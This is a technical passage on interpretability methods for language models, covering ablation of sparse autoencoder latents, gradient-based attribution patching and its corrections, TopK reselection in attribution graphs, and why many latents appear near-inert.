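The effect of depth differs between models. In Gemma-2-2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter. In Gemma-3-1B, the factor was 3 to 4. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average effect was largest at layer 1 (−1.83) and shrank to −0.11 by layer 30.

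In the Gemma models, ablating latents in early layers disrupted the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much as ablating latents in late layers. Cho and colleagues measured this with the *logit lens*, which applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate activation to see which tokens it would make most likely. Part of the gap may arise because early layers have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter, so a total over later layers would be larger even if each one were disrupted equally.

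The largest difference is between families of dictionaries. GemmaScope is Google's public set of JumpReLU dictionaries. LlamaScope's dictionaries, made for Llama models, were trained with TopK and then converted to JumpReLU.

| Model and dictionary | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in the token's logit | "Recovery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
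| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

"Recovery" is the share of latents whose token has a logit-lens rank after the ablation of at most twice its earlier rank. Cho and colleagues interpret the high LlamaScope figures as local redundancy, meaning that other latents still carry the token's identity. The name "recovery" is misleading because they read the rank at the ablated layer, before any later layer could compensate for the ablation. The figure is therefore evidence about redundancy, not self-repair.

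Recovery is an imperfect measure even of redundancy. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest recovery but also by far the largest median drop in the final logit. A token that leads the others by a wide margin can still rank first after losing much of its logit, so an unchanged rank doesn't imply that another latent has compensated for the ablated one.

Since Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their dictionaries, comparisons within one model are more informative. Across 627 pairs of latents matched by token and layer, ablating the BatchTopK latent lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, and ablating the GemmaScope latent lowered it by 196. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the latent for "al" (as in "et al.") changed the logit by −2.72 with BatchTopK and −0.38 with GemmaScope. GemmaScope uses the JumpReLU activation rule, but in a comparison of two layer 1 dictionaries of equal width,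 ablating JumpReLU latents lowered the token's rank more than ablating TopK latents (311 places against 200). Cho and colleagues infer that the activation rule alone can't explain the difference and suspect that the rest of the training recipe contributes. For TopK, the average logit change also shrank from −0.152 to −0.036 as k, the number of active latents, rose from 25 to 100, as one would expect if the effect is spread over more latents.

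### A few large effects and many tiny ones

The medians in the table are far smaller than the averages by word type. In six of the seven combinations, the median single-token latent changes its own token's logit by less than 0.03, and in five by less than 0.006, so a minority of latents must account for most of the average. This skew affects how the effects should be summarised.

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) shows this shape most clearly. It samples 300 latents from each of nine GemmaScope dictionaries, which cover two depths, three widths and between 22 and 445 active latents per token. The largest effect was 33 to 464 times the median, depending on the dictionary. The top 5% of latents, 15 out of 300, accounted for 36% to 73% of the total effect. At 73%, the average effect of those 15 latents is about 50 times the average effect of the other 285.

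Because the tail is so heavy, a few latents can determine the result of a comparison between groups. In a sample of 240 latents, the variance of effects in one group was 42.1 times that in the other. Dropping the latent with the largest effect reduced this ratio to 7.2, but the ratio of medians did not change. The share of latents with effects above the controls' 99th percentile was also unstable, ranging from 4.2% to 39.6% when the latents were resampled. The paper therefore recommends reporting how the result changes as the latents with the largest effects are dropped one by one.

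The choice of measure also changes how heavy the tail of the distribution appears. For small effects, KL divergence grows with the square of the logit change, so a latent with 20 times the median logit change may have about 400 times the median KL divergence. Ratios of maximum to median are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same measure.

Ablating the most important latents can raise the loss substantially. Delisle and Tan ablated the 50 most important latents in each of six models one at a time and added up the increases in loss. In GPT-2 the sum was 4.83 nats per prediction, or about 0.1 per latent, averaged over all text. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.83, or less than 0.02 per latent. The sum does not always fall as models get larger. It was 1.86 in Pythia-70M and 2.68 in the much larger Pythia-1.4B.

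Results were different when *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) ablated latents in Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. All 392 ablations made the forecast worse. In a middle layer, the largest effect was 30.5 times the median. In the last encoder layer, this ratio was 3.9 in a test of 64 latents and 1.03 in a test of 200. The paper concludes that the model uses every latent tested.

The ratio of 1.03 may have another explanation. Different latents seem unlikely to have almost exactly the same effect across all 200 ablations, but a dropped error term would add the same offset to each one, producing this pattern and making every ablation look harmful. Here too, ablating a silent latent would show whether this is the cause.

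Averages alone can be hard to interpret. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) measured the average KL divergence per ablated latent before and after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. The average fell from 0.695 to 0.268 in Gemma 3 and from 0.907 to 0.684 in Gemma 2, but rose from 0.497 to 0.565 in Llama. The paper suggests that pruning makes the Gemma models spread information over more latents. A change in a few very influential latents could also lower the average, and medians would help distinguish these explanations.

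## Estimating ablation effects from gradients

Exact ablation requires a separate run of the model's later layers for each latent on each text. A passage of 128 tokens with 100 active latents per token contains 12,800 latent values at one layer, so removing each one separately takes 12,800 runs. Batching these runs saves time but doesn't reduce the computation. Researchers who want to compare thousands of latents often estimate the effects from the gradient of the output instead, which takes about as much computation as a few forward passes, regardless of the number of latents. The estimate is often close but is occasionally off by a factor of 30.

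### One estimate for every latent

The gradient g lists how fast the output F changes as each coordinate of the activation x changes. A small edit Δ changes F by about Δ · g. Ablating a latent while keeping the error term makes the edit −zd, so

F(x − zd) − F(x) ≈ −z (d · g)

The right-hand side is the latent's *attribution*. Neel Nanda proposed the general technique, which he called attribution patching. One backward pass gives g at every token position, and multiplying g by the decoder matrix gives d · g for every latent in the dictionary. Summing a latent's attributions over positions estimates the effect of removing it everywhere. If the latent is set to a value r instead of zero, the factor −z becomes r − z.

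The encoder only computes z, so a JumpReLU threshold or a TopK rule at the ablated layer doesn't affect the gradient. An experimenter who drops the error term has to take the gradient at the reconstruction x̂ instead of at x, because the baseline run then starts from x̂.

The earlier example with F(x) = x₁x₂ and x = (3.0, 1.2) shows when the estimate is exact. The gradient is (1.2, 3.0). A latent with direction (1, 0) and value 2.5 has an attribution of −2.5 × 1.2 = −3.0, which is its true effect because F is linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed. A latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 2.0 changes both coordinates. Its attribution is −6.24, but removing it moves F from 3.6 to −0.72, a change of −4.32.

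Gradients work well for estimating the effects of many latents on one output number, such as a loss or a logit difference, because a single backward pass covers all the latents. Each output number needs its own backward pass, however, so estimating the change in all 50,257 logits of GPT-2 would take 50,257 passes. Ablating one latent directly gives the exact change in all of these logits for that latent.

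For latents that fire rarely, one also has to multiply the latent's value by the slope d · g at each token before averaging. Suppose that on 1% of tokens a latent has the value 10 and d · g is 0.5, and that both are 0 on all the others. The average attribution is −0.01 × 10 × 0.5 = −0.05. Multiplying the average value by the average slope instead gives −0.1 × 0.005 = −0.0005, which is a hundred times too small.

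### Where the straight line fails

The gradient describes how the output changes only near the latent's actual activation, while an ablation moves the latent to zero. If the output doesn't change linearly between those two points, the estimate can be too small, too large or have the wrong sign. The table shows an example of each for a latent with the value 3.

| Output F(z) | True effect of zeroing | Attribution |
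|---|---|---|
| tanh(z) | −0.995 | −0.030 |
| max(0, z − 2) | −1 | −3 |
| z(4 − z) | −3 | +6 |

The tanh function levels off near 1 for large inputs, which is called *saturation*. At z = 3 its slope is only 0.0099, so the attribution is −3 × 0.0099, or about −0.03, although removing the latent takes the output from almost 1 to 0. For max(0, z − 2), the estimate is too large. The slope at 3 is 1, and the estimate applies that slope over the whole distance from 3 to 0, even though the output stops falling once z reaches 2.

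Saturation is likely in a transformer's attention, because a softmax sets the weight on each token. Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 5 and 0, and one latent contributes the whole 5. The weight on the first token is 0.993. Removing the latent lowers it to 0.5, a fall of 0.493, but the gradient estimate of the fall is only 0.033.

A small total effect can also be the sum of large effects that nearly cancel. If removing a latent lowers a logit by 1.0 along one path and raises it by 0.9 along another, the true total is −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by only 10%, the estimated total is −0.01, and the latent looks ten times less important than it is.

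János Kramár and colleagues addressed both problems in 2024 with a method called AtP*. To handle saturated attention, it recomputes the attention weights exactly after the edit and uses the gradient for the rest of the computation. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) reimplemented AtP* from its description and tested it on attention heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, using 20 prompts. It lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons. Zhang and Wang were comparing AtP* with their own correction, so an independent test would carry more weight.

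### Averaging the gradient along the way

If the slope changes between the latent's value and zero, one can measure it at several points and take the average. This is the idea of *integrated gradients*, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. The true effect is exactly

−z ∫₀¹ d · ∇F(x − s z d) ds

where s runs from 0 (no edit) to 1 (full ablation). In practice a sum over N points replaces the integral.

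Marks and colleagues used N = 10 points, starting at the replacement value and ending one step short of the original value. For tanh(z) at z = 3, this gives −1.14, which is about 15% too large instead of 97% too small. Using the midpoints of the ten intervals would give −0.995, which is correct to three decimals.

Integrated gradients take ten forward and ten backward passes to follow one latent's own path, whereas exact ablation takes a single forward pass. They save computation only if many latents share the same passes. Marks and colleagues share passes among nodes that don't depend on each other, such as the latents of one layer. The number of passes then grows with the number of steps N and with the number of layers that must be handled one after another, but not with the number of latents.

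When all the latents of a layer share the same passes, they move towards their replacement values together, which changes the quantity the method estimates.

| Output | Exact effect of removing one latent | Plain attribution | Shared path, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂ | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| min(1, z₁ + z₂) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In both rows, removing both latents lowers the output by 1, and the shared path splits this loss evenly between them. Here the plain gradient gives the exact effect of ablating one latent, which the even split does not. The split can still be a sensible way to assign credit, and in the second row it shows that the latents matter as a pair.

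### Checks against exact ablation

Marks and colleagues compared plain attribution and integrated gradients with exact effects on 30 sentences in which a relative clause separates the verb from the subject it must agree with. They plotted every latent and error term of Pythia-70M at each token position, with separate plots for the attention, MLP and residual stream of each layer. Plain attribution was accurate for most components but underestimated effects in the layer 0 MLP and the residual stream of early layers. Integrated gradients were clearly more accurate there, so they used them for their circuits. They give no summary statistic for the fit, and the comparison covers one task in a very small model.

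Gradient estimates are plausibly less accurate in early layers, because an edit there passes through more nonlinear steps before it reaches the output. Zhang and Wang measured how quickly the curvature of the output changes along the path of an edit in GPT-2. The typical rate fell from 0.065 in layer 0 to 0.0001 in layer 11. They found no such steady decline in Gemma-2-2B, so the pattern may not hold for every model.

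*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* tests the gradient estimate on larger models and keeps the error term in each ablation. It uses one residual stream dictionary per model and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two-digit numbers. The output is the log-probability of the correct answer.

The researchers compared the gradient with their final-token probe, a linear regression of the output on the activation's component along the latent's direction. Multiplying the regression slope by the average edit gives the probe's estimate of the change in output. The probe measures correlation across ordinary prompts, which can differ from the effect of an edit. For example, if two coordinates of the activation are always equal and the output equals the second, a probe on the first fits the output perfectly with a slope of 1. But changing the first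 coordinate alone does not affect the output, so the gradient with respect to it is correctly zero.

The table shows how often each method predicted the right sign for ablations with a nonzero effect. The last column gives the share of ablations where the probe implied almost no change but the gradient estimate was not negligible.

| Model | Gradient | Probe | Probe implied almost no change |
|---|---|---|---|
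| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 4% |

The probe does worse than chance partly because a prediction of zero counts as a miss. Most latents in the last column are inactive at the final token, where the probe can't detect them. Part of the gap between the two methods therefore reflects a weak baseline. The gradient's score of 91% to 97% doesn't depend on the comparison, but it covers only the sign of the effect, not its size.

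Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that ranks latents by how their values vary with the output selected 39 latents for this task. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while zeroing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. The edit vector for the top-ranked latent was four times as long as the one for the 23rd. Gradient attribution, which used a single backward pass, came close to predicting both results. The researchers chose this example with a rule they wrote after seeing the overall results. The rule required attribution to have outperformed the statistical ranking, and no other case satisfied it.

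They also measured how far from the original activation the gradient stays useful, by adding multiples of a latent's direction at the last token. For steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, the estimate matched the measured response almost perfectly. At a step as large as the latent's highest observed value, the estimate still had the right sign for nearly all pairs of latent and task. At five times that value, the measured response differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size for most pairs. Zeroing a latent at one position changes its value by at most its highest value, so ordinary ablations stay within the range where the estimate mostly works.

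A gradient ranking can also be used to select latents for exact ablation. The researchers used each method to pick up to ten latents per task, then ablated each set on prompts not used for selection and averaged the effect. For every model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes. On average, attribution did better than the statistical ranking from the "Turkish" example in three models and worse in Gemma-2-2B.

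### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang ask where the error of the estimate comes from. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to the activation. For a latent's edit, the error is

[F(x − zd) − F(x)] − [−z (d · g)] = ½ z² (dᵀHd) + remainder

The remainder shrinks with the cube of the edit's length, so for moderate edits the curvature term should dominate. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature cannot be estimated from the known shape of the edited neuron's activation function. The curvature of the whole remaining network differed from the neuron's own by a factor of 2 to 66, the two were practically uncorrelated (0.04), and a correction based on the neuron alone produced errors above 750%. The error in the gradient estimate comes mostly from how later layers respond to the edit. This must be true for a dictionary latent, because its contribution is added to the activation,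 and addition has no curvature.

Two passes are enough to compute dᵀHd without building the full matrix H. A backward pass gives the gradient, and a second pass differentiates the dot product of the gradient and the edit d. In the example F(x) = x₁x₂, the correction for the latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) is +1.92, which raises the estimate from −6.24 to the true value, −4.32. The correction is exact because the third derivatives of F are zero.

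It helps much less when saturation is severe, as tanh(z) at z = 3 shows.

| Method | Estimate | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | −0.030 | 1 |
| Gradient and curvature | −0.118 | 2 |
| Gradient and curvature in five steps | −0.977 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | −1.14 | 10 |
| Exact ablation | −0.995 | none (one forward pass) |

The curvature is also nearly zero on the flat part of the curve, so it gives little information about the steep part below. Dividing the edit into five steps and correcting each one solves this, but requires ten backward passes.

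Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with up to 9 billion parameters, mostly by replacing the outputs of attention heads and other components with their values on an altered prompt. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient alone | One correction | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients |
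|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, naming the recipient | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, naming the recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

A single correction made the Pythia estimates twice as bad because the edits were too large for it. No method gave accurate estimates on factual recall. Zhang and Wang computed integrated gradients separately for each head, which converge to the exact effect with enough steps, so the remaining 41% must come from abrupt changes in the gradient between the ten steps or from the measurement.

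The errors were far smaller when they tried the method on dictionary latents. They used dictionaries of 24,576 latents at layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 small, and tested about 2,500 latents per layer whose replacement had a measurable effect on the naming task. The correction cut the mean absolute error by 81.5% at layer 5 and by 85.5% at layer 9. But plain attribution already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects. A latent usually contributes only a small part of the activation, so replacing it changes the activation less than replacing a whole head does, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate. A few latents with large effects can dominate a correlation, so it could be this high even if the relative errors among the many tiny effects were large. This is one task in one small model, but it suggests that most latents don't need the curvature correction.

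Computing the correction separately for each latent also takes more compute than exact ablation, because two backward passes take more compute than one forward pass. Zhang and Wang describe a version that takes less compute by using one curvature product for all components. If the components interact, each component's correction then includes its interactions with the others. For F = z₁z₂ with both values at 1, the shared product would change the estimate for each component from −1, which is correct, to −0.5.

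They suggest correcting only suspicious components, as a compromise. Their *reliability score* divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the estimate. For tanh(z) at z = 3 the score is about 3, far above their threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M this threshold flagged 40% of the heads and neurons and caught 89% of those whose estimate was off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large. The score misses errors caused by sharp corners. For example, max(0, z − 2) has no curvature at z = 3, so its score is zero even though the estimate is three times too large.

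### Spending a few exact ablations

A researcher who can run exact ablations on only some latents has to choose which ones. Choosing those with the largest estimates can miss the latents with the largest errors, because saturated latents have small estimates even when their exact effects are large. In one example from GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found an attention head that ranked 7th by its exact effect and 27th by its estimate.

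Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use some of their exact measurements to correct the estimates they don't check. They rank the components of a prompt by estimated effect, measure a small sample from every part of the ranking, and subtract each sampled component's estimate from its exact effect. They use the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates, then add the median difference from the sample to every unchecked estimate. For example, if five sampled components give differences of −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.05 and −0.40, they add −0.03. Using the median keeps the one extreme error from distorting the other estimates.

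On MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computation on the largest estimates alone. The gain was bigger for averages over many prompts of the same task, because the estimate for a given component tends to be wrong in the same way each time. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in the estimated average effects of attention heads on factual recall by 75% to 79%.

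Zhang and colleagues studied neurons and attention heads, not latents. The median correction helps only if most errors on a prompt have the same sign. Most latents in a dictionary have effects close to zero. If the GPT-2 result above is typical, their errors are also close to zero, so the correction might change very little. Learning each latent's usual error over many prompts seems more promising, but it works only for latents that fire on enough of them.

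### Predicting the next dictionary's latents

Researchers sometimes want to estimate an ablation's effect on the latents of a later dictionary. They then take the gradient of each later latent's pre-activation with respect to the earlier latent, and collect these gradients in an *attribution graph*. If the later dictionary uses TopK, its selection rule adds a problem that doesn't arise for logits.

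Suppose the later dictionary keeps the two largest pre-activations, 4.0 and 2.0, and the next largest is 1.9. Removing a latent in the earlier layer lowers the second pre-activation from 2.0 to 1.8. The third latent is now selected instead of the second, so the second latent's activation falls from 2.0 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 1.9. A graph that keeps the original selection predicts a change of −0.2 for the second latent and none for the third. The norm of its error is 95% of the norm of the true change, so it is barely more accurate than predicting no change.

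Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five public pairs of TopK dictionaries at successive layers of small Pythia models. Zeroing one latent changed which latents the next dictionary selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in latent values. In a comparable pair of ReLU dictionaries, latents that started or stopped firing accounted for only 5% of the squared change, because a ReLU latent's value doesn't jump when it crosses zero.

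Li proposes adding the predicted change to every pre-activation of the later dictionary, then reselecting the active latents by applying the TopK rule again. In the example above, this gives the exact answer. For the dictionaries at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, it reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. Most of the gain came from reselecting, since a version that estimated every pre-activation but kept the old cutoff did far worse. The advantage disappeared for large joint ablations. When Li removed all 16 active latents at a position together, reselecting gave an error of 0.670, slightly above the ordinary graph's 0.631.

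Even for single latents, the gradient estimate was slower than recomputing on a graphics processor. Rerunning the one layer between the dictionaries for all 48 interventions at a position took 2.9 milliseconds, while building the graph and reselecting took 10.3 milliseconds. Recomputing is the better choice for a researcher who needs only the new latent values.

More accurate latent values also didn't lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li wrote the predicted values into layer 4 of Pythia-70M, held the error term at its baseline, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 logits with reselection and 0.146 without it. Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.237.

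The cause is the frozen error term. In the example, the activation may have moved by only about 0.2, but the decoder removes 2.0 of one direction and adds 1.9 of another. If the directions are perpendicular, the reconstruction moves by 2.8. In the real model the error term changes too and cancels the excess. Li found that in the five public pairs, the part of the reconstruction's change due to latents entering or leaving the selected set was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the change in the model's own activation. The ordinary graph leaves these jumps out, which makes its latent values wrong but its activation less wrong. The test covers one task and one pair of dictionaries. Taking the gradient through the model's own layers is a safer way to estimate an ablation's effect on the output, because no later dictionary has to select latents.

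## Latents whose removal changes almost nothing

In most surveys of single-latent ablation, the typical latent is *near-inert*, meaning that removing it changes the chosen measure by almost nothing. Gradient estimates reproduce these tiny effects with little compute but don't explain them. At least seven situations can produce a near-zero effect, and only one of them justifies saying that the model doesn't use the latent.

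| Cause | Example | Check | Is the latent unused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent doesn't fire on the test text | An Arabic-script latent tested on English news | Count the tokens on which it fires | Unknown |
| The edit is small | The latent has the value 0.2, and its maximum is 10 | Repeat the test where its value is high | Only where it is weak |
| Later layers don't read the direction | The output depends on the first coordinate and the latent writes to the second | Subtract several times its contribution and see whether the output still stays put | Yes, for the texts and outputs tested |
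| Other latents carry the same information | Later layers need only one of two latents | Ablate both together | No, but the model can do without it |
| The output is flat around the activation | The output switches when a coordinate falls below 5, and removal lowers it from 9 to 7 | Subtract several times its contribution and look for a jump | No |
| The measure or token position is wrong | Removal lowers the logits of both candidate names equally, and the test records only their difference | Record the KL divergence at every later position | No |
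| Later layers repair the loss | A later attention head adds back most of what the ablation removed | Compare the direct effect with the total effect | No |

It makes sense to start by counting the tokens on which a latent fires, because this takes one run of the encoder. The other checks need more care because two causes can give the same result. Suppose a neuron outputs min(1, z₁ + z₂) and both latents have the value 1. Removing the first changes nothing, because the second is enough to keep the output at 1. But the output is also flat around this activation, and subtracting twice the first latent's contribution lowers it from 1 to 0. A response to a larger edit therefore shows that the latent's direction affects the output, but it doesn't show whether the removal had no effect because of redundancy or because of a flat region. Distinguishing the two requires ablating the second latent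 too.

Larger edits also need to be compared with edits of the same length along other directions. Layer normalisation rescales the whole activation, so a long enough edit along a direction that otherwise has no effect will shrink everything else and change the output.

### Splitting and absorption

A latent can be inactive on a text that clearly contains the property in its label, because another latent represents that part of the property. Bricken and colleagues noticed that one latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one, and called this *feature splitting*. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in a GemmaScope dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with an uppercase "L", so ablating the uppercase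 latent on lowercase text has no effect.

To detect splits, they trained a classifier for each first letter that could use only k latents. They counted a split whenever raising k by one increased the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Splits like this one are fairly harmless because both latents are easy to find and label.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A general latent appears to track a property but doesn't activate on some tokens that have it, and a more specific latent writes the general direction instead. Chanin and colleagues prove that training favours this whenever one property always comes with another. For example, let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "is the word *short*", where both are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation for "short" is f₁ + f₂. A single latent for "short" that writes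 f₁ + f₂ can reconstruct this activation, so the "starts with S" latent doesn't need to activate.

- The general latent has encoder weights f₁ − δf₂ and decoder direction f₁.
- The specific latent has encoder weights f₂ and decoder direction f₂ + δf₁.

On "short", the general latent has the value 1 − δ and the specific latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

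which is exact for every δ. But the latent values add up to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the general latent is completely silent on "short". If 5% of activations contain both properties and 20% contain only the general one, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25, with no loss of accuracy.

Absorption lowers the total of the latents' values even if training holds every decoder direction at length 1. The specific latent's direction then can't grow to a length of 1.41, so its value must be 1.41 instead, which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption.

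Results from small trained dictionaries matched the proof. Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary with four latents on artificial activations built from four properties. When the properties occurred independently, each latent learned one of them. When one property occurred only alongside a more general one, absorption appeared. The absorption was often partial if the general property varied in strength.

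| Strength of general property | Strength of specific property | Value of general latent | Value of specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

In the second row, the general property is at full strength, but the specific latent supplies most of it, so ablating the general latent removes only 0.22 of the property. It would be wrong to conclude from this weak effect that the model hardly uses the property.

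### Finding the absorbing latent by ablation

Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption while studying how Gemma-2-2B spells. They prompted the model with a few examples of the form "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. They ablated latents at the new word's position and kept the error term.

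In a layer 3 dictionary, one latent fires on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fires there instead, and ablating it had a far larger effect than ablating any other latent on that token. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with that of a linear classifier trained to recognise words starting with "S", about a fifth of the general latent's similarity. But its activation on "short" is about five times the general latent's usual activation, so each latent contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction when it fires.

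The large effect could still have come from something else the specific latent writes. To test this, the researchers removed the classifier's direction from the latent's contribution and ablated what remained. The effect nearly vanished, so the model was relying on the "starts with S" part of the contribution to name the letter.

They turned this into a score for whole dictionaries. For each letter, they collected the tokens that the classifier gets right but on which none of the letter's own latents were active. They then used integrated gradients to estimate every latent's ablation effect on those tokens. A token counts as absorption if the most damaging latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the classifier's direction and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number that the classifier gets right.

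Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including TopK dictionaries for a Llama model, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The thresholds were set by inspecting examples by hand. The score probably underestimates absorption, because it misses tokens where several latents share the absorbed direction and tokens where the general latent still fires weakly.

The score also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to the final position. After that, ablating anything at the word's position has little effect, even if the latent there still represents the letter. The near-zero result comes from the token position. The same ablation a few layers earlier, or at the final position, might have a large effect.

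### An audit of silent latents

Researchers who want a latent for a known property often choose the one whose decoder direction is closest to the property's direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether removing latents chosen this way has any effect. The test used a small artificial model so that the true directions would be known exactly. The model compresses 32 numbers, each of which is zero 95% of the time, into eight and is trained to reconstruct the originals. It learned to represent only the 22 most important inputs.

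Bal trained two TopK dictionaries of 128 latents on the eight-number activations, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13. On average, only about one of the 22 represented inputs is present at a time, so the poor dictionary spreads roughly one input over 13 latents. For each input, Bal chose the latent with the best-matching direction and ablated it in 500 cases where only that input was present. In the poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 chosen latents never fired in those cases, so ablating them changed nothing. In the good dictionary, 2 of the 22 never fired.

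Only one of the 17 latents met the usual standard for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, although the paper's abstract says all of them did. For the other 16, the dictionary had no latent that close to the true direction, and it is not very surprising that a loosely matched latent stays silent. Bal also retrained both dictionaries with settings that make the results reproducible, and counted only latents above the threshold.

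| Dictionary | First run: best matches that never fired | Second run: matches above 0.90 that never fired |
|---|---|---|
| Good (k = 4) | 2 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Poor (k = 13) | 17 of 22 | 3 of 18 |

For the good dictionary, the number of latents whose removal changed almost nothing was the same in both runs, but for the poor dictionary the share of such latents fell from 77% to 17%. The second poor dictionary was also much better than the first, since it matched 18 inputs above the threshold. The 77% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often removing a well-matched latent has almost no effect.

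The directions of the remaining silent latents matched almost perfectly, with similarities up to 0.9998. The artificial model had stored certain pairs of inputs along the same line in opposite directions, and the dictionary learned one latent for each such line. Because latent values can't be negative, the latent fires for one input of the pair and never for the other. But Bal's matching ignored the sign of the similarity, so the latent counted as a match for both.

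Ablating the latent when only the opposite input was present had no effect, because the latent was inactive. Yet adding the latent's direction with a negative sign raised that input's output 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. A latent with zero ablation effect can therefore have a direction that the model's output stage is very sensitive to. Bal accurately describes such latents as impossible to monitor but possible to steer with, although the encoder could never give the latent the negative value that this steering requires.

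Bal also applied the method to a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-written concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. The true directions are unknown in a real model, so Bal estimated each one from the difference between the average activations on the two sets of prompts, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matching latents never fired. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of such silent matches runs from below 1% to about 58%, so we learn almost nothing from this check about how common they are in language models.

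Another problem was that one latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal suggests that the dictionary has too few separate directions, but crude estimates of the concept directions could produce the same pattern.

### Ignored directions and flat regions

A latent is unused in the strict sense if no later layer responds to its direction. This doesn't appear to be the usual case. In Lee and Heimersheim's GPT-2 experiments, pushing along latent directions changed the output more than pushing along random ones in every dictionary they tried. Latents from sparser dictionaries had larger effects. Compared with a stricter baseline, latent directions had larger effects in some dictionaries and smaller effects in others. These results are averages, so some individual latents may still be unused in this sense.

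Ablating a latent can also barely change the output because the edit is too small to move the activation out of a region where the output is nearly constant. In 2024, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel reported that GPT-2's output hardly changes in response to small changes around a real activation, and called these regions *activation plateaus*. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped them by moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's after the first layer. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very", which Qwen2-0.5B continues with "quiet", and "The house at the end of the street was in", which it continues with "a". The output stayed almost constant, jumped partway, and then stayed almost constant again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust",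 it changed at a steady rate.

The jumps became sharper with training and model size, and models with random weights had none. Janiak and colleagues found similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. This exception matters because many ablation studies use Gemma dictionaries.

When the activation is in a flat region, several latents can matter together even though removing any one of them changes nothing. In the table's example, the output switches when a coordinate falls below 5. If the coordinate is 9 and three latents each contribute 2, removing one leaves 7 and the output stays the same, but removing all three leaves 3 and the output switches. It would be a mistake to call these latents unused, because together they keep the coordinate above 5.

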